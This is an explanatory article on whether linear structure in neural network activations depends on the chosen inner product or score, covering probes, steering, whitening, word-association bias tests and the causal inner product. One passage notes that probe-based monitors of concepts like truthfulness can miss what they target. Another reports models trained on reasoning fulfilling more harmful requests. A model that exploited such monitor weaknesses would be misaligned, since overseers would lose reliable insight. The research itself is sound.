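# When linear structure in neural representations is a statistical artifact: how the choice of metric creates or hides it

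## What does it mean to say that a network represents a concept linearly?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one axis per number. This space has around a thousand axes in small language models and many thousands in larger ones. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts, such as sentiment, gender or truth, as directions in this space. In 2013, researchers found that the step from "king" to "queen" in a network's word vectors roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". The hypothesis has since become a working assumption of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside networks. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues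 (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

### Reading sentiment from an activation

A made-up network represents each film review with an activation of only two numbers. The first grows with the length of the review, and the second depends on whether the review is favourable. A short favourable review gives (10, 1), a short hostile one (10, −1), a long favourable one (30, 1) and a long hostile one (30, −1).

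A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that someone trains to read a property of the input from activations. For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies the activation h by a weight vector w, adds a constant b and converts the sum into a probability:

p(favourable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

With w = (0, 3) and b = 0, the favourable reviews get a probability of 0.95 and the hostile ones 0.05. The difference of means is simpler and needs no training. It is the average of the favourable activations minus the average of the hostile ones, which here is (20, 1) − (20, −1) = (0, 2). Either w or the difference of means can serve as a concept direction, a vector in activation space that represents the concept.

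Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used both methods and three others to find a sentiment direction from templated film reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, the probe's weights and the difference of means pointed almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.991 (1 would be the same direction). When the researchers added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction to a model's activations, its continuations of a glowing review became hostile but stayed coherent.

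### Several claims under one word

That study supports more than one claim, and the word "linear" is used for all of them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that a probe can read the concept. The second is that pairs of inputs or words that differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors. The third is that adding the concept's direction changes only that concept in the output. People often also claim that different concepts have orthogonal (perpendicular) directions, and that the concept accounts for much of the variance in the activations.

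A linear classifier can read a concept even when the differences between paired examples are not parallel, and it can fail when they are. Suppose a hostile review sits at (−1, 0) and its favourable twin at (1, 0), while a second pair sits at (−1, 0) and (1, 9). The first coordinate sorts all four correctly, but the two differences, (2, 0) and (2, 9), have a cosine of only 0.22. If the pairs instead lie on a single line, one running from −1 to 1 and the other from 9 to 11, the differences are identical, but no threshold separates the favourable reviews at 1 and 11 from the hostile ones at −1 and 9.

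In one place the two claims do meet. A language model's last step scores each candidate word y by multiplying the final activation λ with a vector γ(y) for that word, so that

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Park and colleagues proved that if the word-vector differences for all male–female pairs are parallel, their common direction is a probe for gender. Most probing is done in the middle of the network, but the derivation covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out.

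In practice too, a direction that detects a concept well can be poor for steering. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions in Llama-3.1-70B at a point where the model moves either into code or into reasoning. A linear probe separated the two states perfectly on held-out data, but its direction was weak at suppressing tool use. Average use was 1.235 with the probe's direction and 0.235 with the difference of means. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a partial explanation: training a probe picks up directions that predict the concept but have little effect on the output. Restricting probes to the more effective directions improved steering substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

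The evidence is less clear for the opposite case, in which a direction steers the model but the concept cannot be decoded. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built difference-of-means directions for 12 simple word tasks in six models, for a total of 72 combinations. In 10 of them, the direction steered the model even though the model's output map, applied to the intermediate layers, could not recover the answer at any depth. In 3, the output map recovered the answer but the direction did not steer the model. However, the output map is a fixed read-out, not a probe trained for the task, and a small nonlinear probe that Nadaf trained found the answer in 5 of the 10. The result is therefore better evidence that the output map can miss the answer than that the answer cannot be decoded.

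Concept directions may not be orthogonal simply because the space has too few dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles, so the direction for a third independent concept cannot be orthogonal to both of the others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses this case to show how steering one concept disturbs neighbouring concepts. Every concept in the plane might still be readable and steerable.

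A concept can be easy to read from a network's activations and still account for very little of their variance. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. In the layers they chose, a single direction carried over 99% of the variance across emotionally neutral text. They removed that direction from a set of eight emotion vectors and projected the activations for tweets onto what was left. They could still classify 88% of the tweets correctly as positive or negative in the smaller model and 90% in the larger. Probes that used the whole activation did only a few percentage points better.

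Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". Part of their reason is that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by ten, a steering vector computed as a difference of means grows tenfold in that coordinate, while a probe's weight there must shrink to a tenth of its value to give the same reading.

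### The weak form, the strong form and a form one can test

The hypothesis also has a strong form, in which every feature that a network uses corresponds to a linear direction, and a weak form, in which some features do. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew this distinction in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), judging the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative". In a later review posted under the essay, Smith thought the title should have said "is wrong". Smith was most confident in rejecting a version that also assumes each direction has a single meaning a person can understand, and was only sceptical of the version without that assumption.

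One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether a circle counts against linearity depends on the definition. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic concedes that its influential earlier definition conflated the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle of weekdays violates the first idea but may well satisfy the second, which Anthropic's researchers regard as the deeper property.

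The weak form has the opposite trouble, since almost nothing can refute it. Whenever a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim name four things: the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The feature includes a rule for scoring errors and a tolerance ε. The claim is then that some linear map, with weights W and constant b, keeps the average error on the data within the tolerance:

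average over inputs x of loss(W·h(x) + b, label(x)) ≤ ε

If the loss counts each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, the left-hand side is simply one minus the accuracy.

The results of Khan and colleagues show why it helps to be this specific. One could claim that the fourteenth layer of the smaller Qwen2.5 linearly represents whether tweets in a standard collection are positive or negative, with a tolerance of 10% errors. Their probe on the full activation makes 8.3% errors, so the claim holds. On sentences from film reviews, the error rises to 10.9%, which misses the tolerance. A better linear map might still meet it, so a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Saying only that "the model represents sentiment linearly" hides the difference between the two datasets. Lee and colleagues also ask authors to state whether they claim only that the information is there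 or that the model uses it, which a probe alone cannot establish.

### Inner products and scores

Cosines, orthogonality and shares of variance require a notion of angle, while probes and differences of means do not. An inner product defines lengths and angles. It takes two vectors and returns a number, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. When M is the identity matrix, this is the Euclidean inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (orthogonal) to −1 (opposite).

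The covariance Σ of a set of activations is a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal. Whitening uses it to even out the data. One subtracts the mean μ and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

After whitening, the data have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Using Euclidean geometry on the whitened data is equivalent to using the inner product given by M = Σ⁻¹ on the centred original data, so whitening amounts to choosing an inner product.

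The choice of metric matters most when the vectors are anisotropic, meaning that a few directions carry most of the variance or all the vectors share a large common component. The four film reviews are anisotropic, with a variance of 100 along length and 1 along sentiment. Whitening subtracts the mean, (20, 0), and divides the length coordinate by ten, which leaves the reviews at the corners of a square.

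| Quantity for the four reviews | Original activations | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe for sentiment | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine between the two favourable-minus-hostile differences | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between the short favourable and short hostile review | 0.98 | 0 |
| Share of all variance that lies along sentiment | 1% | 50% |

The network is the same in every column, but an analyst who looked only at the last row could call sentiment either a negligible detail or half of the representation, depending on the column.

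A score is a number used to grade a probe or a geometric claim. One example is accuracy, the share of cases that a probe classifies correctly. For quantities, the usual score is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the mean. It is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. Its value depends on which variable is predicted from which. Forward R-squared is the share of the concept's variance that a linear probe predicts from activations, and reverse R-squared is the share of the activations' variance that a linear map predicts from the concept. For the original reviews, forward R-squared is 1 and reverse R-squared is about 0.01, the 1% in the table.

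"Metric" can mean either the inner product or the score. Researchers mostly use the Euclidean inner product by default, though training gives them no reason to. Park and colleagues showed that applying any invertible linear map to a model's word vectors, and the matching inverse map to its final activations, leaves every next-word probability unchanged, even though it can change the angles between vectors. They proposed the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently of one another are orthogonal.

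The default metric can hide structure in real models as well as invent it. Khan and colleagues built a positive-versus-negative direction from their emotion vectors and compared it with a sentiment direction taken from labelled tweets. In the smaller model, the cosine between the two was 0.076, which suggests no relation. After they removed the dominant neutral-text direction from the emotion vectors, it rose to 0.717. Probe accuracy on the emotion features barely changed (88.7% before, 88.0% after), so it would not have revealed the difference. Steering did change. At the strongest setting they used, the cleaned direction shifted the model's preference between the words "positive" and "negative" by 0.393, compared with 0.112 for the original direction and 0.187 for the most effective of 50 random directions.

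People already use such directions to monitor and alter models. Probes can read safety-relevant concepts such as truthfulness, although Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) warn in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features a probe weights need not be the ones that drive behaviour. Steering vectors change what a deployed model does without retraining it. A monitor based on a measurement artifact may miss what it was built to detect, and a team that chooses the wrong inner product or score may discard a direction that works. Readers of any report of linear structure therefore need to ask which of its claims depend on the inner product or the score, and how to tell.

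## Which geometric findings change when only the inner product changes?

Two networks can make the same prediction for every input even though the angles between their activations differ. Take a layer that produces an activation h, and suppose the next layer starts by multiplying h by a matrix of weights W. Choose any invertible matrix D, replace every activation h with Dh, and replace W with WD⁻¹. The next layer then computes

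(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh,

which is what it computed before, so the output stays the same. The dot product of two activations u and v does not:

(Du)·(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv.

Measuring the new activations with the Euclidean inner product is therefore the same as measuring the old ones with the inner product uᵀMv, where M = DᵀD. Every inner product has an M of this form, so the right D can produce any of them.

Park and colleagues made this argument for the last layer of a language model. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) makes it for any layer that feeds a linear map. In physics, "gauge freedom" means a choice of description that has no observable effect.

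Multiplying one coordinate by ten, as in the previous section, is one such D. In general, a difference of means v becomes Dv and a probe's weights w become (D⁻¹)ᵀw, so the product w·v does not change.

| Finding | Can D change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy of a linear probe | No | New weights (D⁻¹)ᵀw give the same readings |
| Exactly parallel offsets | No | If one offset is c times another, D keeps it so |
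| Number of independent directions (rank) | No | D is invertible |
| Angles, including right angles | Yes | They depend on M |
| Cosine of nearly parallel offsets | Yes | It depends on M |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Distances and cosines depend on M |
| Share of variance along a direction | Yes | D stretches some directions more than others |

Changing D cannot change the best accuracy a probe can reach, but it can change the accuracy of a fitted probe. This is because most probing software penalises long weight vectors, and their length depends on D.

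There is a stronger result for parallel offsets. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved that, under suitable conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities to the next word or in none of them. For example, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one such model, it is parallel in all the others.

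### Two pairs of vectors

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) lie at 45 degrees. The shear that subtracts the second coordinate from the first leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (1, 1) to (0, 1), which makes the two vectors orthogonal. More generally, for any two vectors that do not lie on one line and any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, some invertible linear map puts the vectors at that angle. Whether two concept directions are orthogonal therefore depends on the inner product as well as the directions.

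The offsets (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, so a researcher might report that they share a direction. Shrinking the first axis tenfold turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Shrinking it a hundredfold instead gives a cosine of −0.98. Exactly parallel offsets would stay parallel under both changes, but offsets in real networks are never exactly parallel. Researchers measure an average cosine, which depends on the inner product.

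Nearest neighbours can also change. In the film-review network of the previous section, the short favourable review at (10, 1) lies 2 units from the short hostile one and 20 units from the long favourable one. Dividing the length coordinate by 20 brings the long favourable review to 1 unit away and leaves the short hostile one at 2, so the nearest neighbour is now the review with the same opinion rather than the one of the same length.

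### The same predictions with other neighbours

Cain tried this on trained networks by inserting a matrix D after a hidden layer and the inverse of D into the next layer's weights. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the predictions did not change and the raw output scores moved by at most 0.000015, but the cosine between pairs of activations shifted by 0.13 on average. In a small network for CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of photographs, the average shift was 0.05.

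Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The overlap between the two lists (entries on both lists divided by entries on either) averaged 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 entries, so about 16% of each list is new. Cain's estimate that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed is therefore too high.

The effect grows as D stretches the space more unevenly. When D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37% of the photographs got a different nearest neighbour. Whitening can stretch the space even more unevenly. The variances of the digit activations ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the narrowest direction about 49 times as much as the widest.

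Cain chose D by hand, so these experiments confirm the algebra but don't show that training ever leaves D undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found that it can in matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use. The method gives every user and every item a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item. Training usually adds a penalty that keeps the numbers small. One common penalty depends only on the product of the two matrices that the model learns. Multiplying one matrix by a diagonal D and the other by D's inverse then changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the training objective has the same value for every such D.

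The cosines between items can then take very different values. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero without changing the recommendations. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that fell into five groups. Three reasonable choices of D gave visibly different patterns of item similarity.

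A second common penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Shrinking one set then means enlarging the other, and only one balance between them minimises the total penalty. This fixes the solution up to a rotation, which leaves every cosine unchanged. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective is at fault. If training holds every item vector at length 1, rescaling the axes would generally violate that constraint, so D can no longer be chosen arbitrarily. Normalising the vectors only after training does not help, because D has already affected their directions. Steck and colleagues also propose training on cosines directly, so the two positions overlap.

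Bouhsine's proof misses an exception. Suppose four items are at the corners of a square, at (±0.71, ±0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.38 and the second by 0.32 keeps all four vectors at length 1, to rounding, but raises the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) from 0 to 0.9. With many items in varied positions, no rescaling can change the cosines while keeping every length at 1.

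### Rogue dimensions

In language models, the Euclidean cosine often depends on a handful of coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into one term per coordinate and averaged each term over randomly paired words in four models, each with 768-dimensional activations. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

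A rough calculation shows how one coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate were exactly 180 for every word, it would add 180², or 32,400, to the dot product of any two words, while the other 767 together could add or subtract only about 460. Two words with exactly opposite values in all 767 would still have a cosine of 0.97.

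Some rogue dimensions also vary widely from word to word, and these determine which pairs of words look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the eleventh layer of BERT, the cosine similarities computed from the remaining coordinates explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero, the ones that most affected the predictions differed from the ones that dominated the cosine, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The rogue dimensions mostly tracked a word's position in the text and punctuation. They proposed standardising every coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

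Standardising and whitening both subtract the mean, which moves the origin, and rescale the activations, which changes the inner product. A coordinate with a large constant value inflates the cosine between two activations, but it cancels when we subtract one activation from another. Moving the origin therefore cannot change the cosine between two differences of means, but rescaling can.

### Word-association tests before and after whitening

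Researchers use cosines to measure social bias in language models, so their conclusions can depend on the inner product too. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares two groups of words, such as European-American and African-American names. For each name w it computes

s(w) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words.

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the names. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

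Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten standard tests on seven models, with and without whitening. Whitening changed whether the result was significant in 22 of the 70 cases (31%), with 12 losing significance and 10 gaining it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of racial bias.

| Model | Test | Effect size before whitening | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments or weapons, with pleasant or unpleasant words | −0.87 | 1.05 |
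| GPT-2 | Maths or arts, with male or female terms | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 | Mental or physical disease, with "temporary" or "permanent" terms | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| GloVe | European-American or African-American names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa variant trained to compare sentences | Instruments or weapons, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | Male or female names, with career or family words | 1.89 | 1.81 |

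The strongest case for whitening comes from GPT-2. Before whitening, the average cosine between random GPT-2 vectors was 0.997, which left almost no room for cosines to differ between pairs. Weapons also appeared more closely associated with pleasant words than musical instruments did, an implausible result that whitening reversed. Whitening also raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings on a standard word-similarity test from 0.26 to 0.62.

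Other models fit this account less well. In the RoBERTa variant, whitening removed nearly all of the expected association between instruments and pleasantness. Whitening also lowered the scores of four of the seven models on a sentence similarity benchmark, with BERT's falling from 0.63 to 0.58. The degree of anisotropy did not predict how many results would change. The ordinary RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had only one changed result, while word2vec, at 0.059, had three.

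We have no independent ground truth for the association between names and pleasantness. When whitening cuts GloVe's effect from 0.95 to 0.24, we therefore cannot tell from the test alone whether it removed a false bias or hid a real one. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without whitening, and warn against treating the lost effects as evidence that models are less biased.

### Is whitening a correction or one more choice?

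Whitening gives every direction the same variance, including directions in which the data hardly vary. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effect in models that turn images and captions into vectors. In one version of CLIP, which matches images with captions, the 95 leading directions out of 768 carried 66% of the average squared distance of image vectors from their mean. After whitening they carried 12%, which is 95 divided by 768. Across the models and data they tested, the leading directions' share fell from 66–69% to 9–27%.

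Ahnouch and Elaachak associate the leading directions with meaning and describe the rest as directions that the model treats as noise. But these minor directions were useful in a test of detecting images that came from an unfamiliar dataset, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The whitened length scored 0.895 with all directions included, 0.896 with only the minor ones, and 0.414 with only the leading ones. Whether whitening amplifies noise or signal therefore depends on what one wants to detect.

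Whitening also requires estimating the covariance, which involves further choices. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a whitened cosine to study why training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe. They compared a direction built from correct versus incorrect solutions with one built from refusing versus complying with harmful requests. In two Qwen2.5 models, the whitened cosine was negative from an early or middle layer onward, which they took as a sign that better reasoning pushes activations away from safe behaviour.

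Zhu and colleagues estimated each covariance from 600 activations, which had 2,048 dimensions in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger. Once the mean is subtracted, 600 points can vary in at most 599 directions, so at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model have no measured variance. Whitening divides by the variance, which is impossible when the variance is zero, so they added 0.001 to the variance in every direction, a standard fix called a ridge term. The whitened inner product then gives a weight of about 1 to a direction with a variance of 1, and a weight of 1,000 to a direction with no measured variance. The two concept directions came from other texts, so they may well extend into the directions with no measured variance. If they do, the ridge term could strongly affect the cosine.

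Zhu and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on movement along the safety direction. In the larger model, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell from 25% to 11%, slightly below its level before the reasoning training. This is good evidence that the safety direction matters, but weaker evidence for the whitened cosine, because the penalty measured movement with the ordinary Euclidean dot product.

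Whitening is generally a sensible default when a few coordinates dominate the cosine similarity, but it does not reveal a true underlying geometry. The choice to whiten needs support from evidence outside the geometry, such as human ratings or the model's behaviour. The next section covers the related practice of whitening a model's output-word vectors.

### A probe can be almost orthogonal to the feature it reads

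The vector that a network adds to represent a concept can differ from the vector that a probe uses to read it, although people often speak of a single "direction" for the concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the two in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. In their model, an activation is a sum of representation vectors a₁, a₂ and so on, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A probe vector b₁ reads the first feature by taking a dot product with the activation. To work well, b₁ needs a dot product near 1 with a₁ and near 0 with the representation vectors of all other features, but it doesn't need to point the same way as a₁.

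A small version of their construction has two features in four dimensions:

a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0)
b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3), b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3)

The dot products b₁·a₁ and b₂·a₂ are 1, and b₁·a₂ and b₂·a₁ are 0, so both probes are perfect. Yet the cosine between a₁ and its probe b₁ is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9, although their features can vary independently. By replacing the 3s with larger numbers, we can bring a feature and its probe arbitrarily close to orthogonal. Garg and colleagues proved that the same can happen with very many features if only a few are active at once.

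They also proved that limits on length rule this out. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, and no probe's reading is off by more than ε, then

cosine(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ (1 − ε)/γ².

All the vectors in the example have length √10 and the readings are exact, so the bound is 1/10, which equals the cosine we found. If the vectors can be no longer than 1 and the error goes to zero, each feature has the same direction as its probe, and different features are orthogonal.

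However, length also depends on the inner product. If we rescale the activations in the same four-vector example, dividing the third coordinate by 30 and multiplying the fourth by 30, the first representation vector becomes (1, 0, 0.1, 0). Its probe must become (1, 0, 0, 0.1) to give the same readings, and the cosine between them is now 0.99. The bound therefore helps only if there is a reason to measure length in one set of coordinates rather than another.

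Likewise, a low cosine between a probe and a difference of means does not show that either one is wrong, because D changes the two vectors in different ways.

### How free is D in a real network?

Real networks restrict the choice of D more than the argument so far has, partly because of their nonlinear steps. Cain inserted D as an extra step after the activation. To get the same result by changing only the network's existing weights, D would have to have the same effect before the nonlinear function that produced the activation as after it. With ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a coordinate by a positive number meets this condition, but a shear does not. Applying the earlier shear to (1, −1) and then ReLU gives (2, 0), while applying ReLU first gives (1, 0). So the existing weights of a ReLU layer could shrink an axis tenfold, as in the second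 example, but they could not produce the shear in the first.

Normalisation restricts D further. Many language models divide each activation by a measure of its Euclidean size before passing it to the next layer. If D stretched some directions more than others, it would change these sizes unevenly and so change what the next layer receives. Rotations preserve these sizes but also leave every cosine unchanged. The simple swap of D and D⁻¹ therefore cannot show that cosines are arbitrary when normalisation comes between the activation and the next weights. Cain acknowledges that normalisation and the connections that carry activations past a layer may limit the choice of coordinates.

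Even so, when a network singles out the Euclidean inner product, the cosine similarity of its activations may not match their similarity in meaning. For example, the models with rogue dimensions all use normalisation. Their normalisation steps also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, so the next weights act on a rescaled version of the activation.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can lead to one scaling rather than another during training, much as the separate penalties did in matrix factorisation. Steck and colleagues still expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems with cosines, since layers may have different penalties and each penalty implies its own scaling.

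The optimiser also matters, because Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations of the weights that determine how strongly one word attends to another. The copies stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant products of weights were 56% apart. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that some random rotations of a model's parameters made Adam perform worse, while others did no harm or even helped.

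Two papers help explain why a few activation coordinates grow so large. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that almost eliminated extreme activations by computing its running averages in rotated coordinates. *S2D* (2026) reviews earlier work in which such outliers disappeared after a rotation with no loss of performance, and concludes that their size is mostly a by-product of optimisation. Rotations do not change cosines, so these results do not settle which angles are meaningful.

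If that is right, it is a good reason to shrink outlier coordinates before computing a cosine. It is a weaker reason for full whitening, which also magnifies the many directions in which the activations barely vary.

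## Does the causal inner product reveal orthogonal concepts or produce them?

The causal inner product is meant to make independent concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues estimated it by whitening the vectors that a model uses to score output words. But whitening brings almost any large set of vectors closer to orthogonal, even vectors that represent nothing. The orthogonality they found could therefore come from the model or from the whitening.

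### One concept, two directions

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen) for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can take any value regardless of the other's value. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

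The model represents a context x by its final activation λ(x) and a candidate word y by its unembedding vector γ(y). These vectors belong to separate spaces, so each concept has two directions. The unembedding direction is shared by differences between words, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), and is used to read the concept from a context. The embedding direction is shared by differences between contexts, such as λ("She is the monarch of England") − λ("He is the monarch of England"). Adding it to λ(x) changes the odds of that concept without changing the odds of any concept separable from it.

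A concept's steering direction can differ from its unembedding direction. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model the unembedding directions for gender and language are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the vectors at 45 degrees in the previous section. Adding (1, 0) to a context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of French over English by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1. A steering vector that changes gender without changing language must have a dot product of 0 with (1, 1), so it points along (1, −1). Similarly, one that changes language without changing gender points along (0, 1).

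Now take the inner product uᵀMv, where M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It makes the two unembedding directions orthogonal, just as the shear in the previous section did. Multiplying by M also turns each unembedding direction into the matching steering vector:

M(1, 0) = (1, −1) and M(1, 1) = (0, 1).

Park and colleagues proved that every causal inner product maps a concept's unembedding direction to its steering direction. Let M be the matrix of the inner product and γ_W the unembedding direction of a concept W. Then Mγ_W has a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept separable from W, and a positive one with γ_W itself. When there are enough separable concepts for their directions to span the remaining dimensions, only one direction meets these conditions. The steering direction of W also meets them, so it must be the direction of Mγ_W.

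The definition covers only concepts that single words can express. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that no pair of words captures truthfulness. A pair can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and card rank as well as gender.

### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

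Finding M directly would require the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues instead made an assumption about the vocabulary. If someone draws a word at random, with every word equally likely, learning that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore assumed that the embedding directions of separable concepts give uncorrelated readings across the vocabulary. If the model also has as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, with linearly independent directions, then one causal inner product is

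⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Using it therefore amounts to whitening them.

These are strong conditions. The LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues studied has 4,096 dimensions, so the theorem requires 4,096 mutually separable concepts. They tested 27. Even if the conditions are met, orthogonality does not fully determine M, because it leaves n numbers free in n dimensions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principle for choosing these numbers and used the simplest option.

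### Twenty-seven concepts in two models

Most of the 27 concepts were grammatical, such as verb to past tense or noun to plural. The others included gender, capitalisation, word frequency and four pairs of languages. Park and colleagues averaged the word-pair differences for each concept to get its direction. To test whether the pairs shared a direction, they left out one pair at a time and projected its difference onto the average of the rest. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out differences aligned with the average much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

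Whitening cannot explain this result, because with random vectors a left-out pair's difference would on average have zero projection onto the direction computed from the other pairs. The result supports the claim that a concept's word pairs are roughly parallel, but is not evidence about the angles between concepts.

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product of every pair of those concepts. Most values were near zero, and the larger ones formed blocks of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. Part of this pattern would appear even with random vectors, because some of the word lists overlap. For example, three of the lists pair "accept" with "accepts", "accepted" and "acceptable" respectively. If two concepts start from exactly the same words, and all the word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, their directions have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the words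 mean.

Capitalisation is better evidence. Its direction had a clearly nonzero inner product with English–French, French–German and German–Spanish, but not with French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises every noun and English only proper nouns. Shared words are unlikely to explain this pattern.

They also checked that readings for gender and for English–French were uncorrelated across the vocabulary, as their assumption requires. This adds no independent evidence. With their estimate, the steering direction for a concept is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, so the covariance between the readings for W and Z is

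(Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W)ᵀ Cov(γ) (Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z) = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z,

which is the causal inner product they had already computed.

In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product as well as the causal one, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal one still did better in places. It reduced the large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts, and it showed the relation between English–French and the other pairs involving French, which was mostly absent under the Euclidean one. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the Euclidean inner product did not reflect meaning, while the causal one gave a pattern like LLaMA-2's.

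Nguyen and Leng's measurements help explain the LLaMA-2 result. In the chat versions of the model, the centred unembedding vectors spread out by similar amounts in most directions, so whitening changes their angles little. Concept directions for truthfulness and utility were also similar with Euclidean and whitened lengths. Whitening therefore cannot be the main cause of orthogonality in LLaMA-2, but it could be in Gemma-2B.

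### Animals, mammals and polytopes

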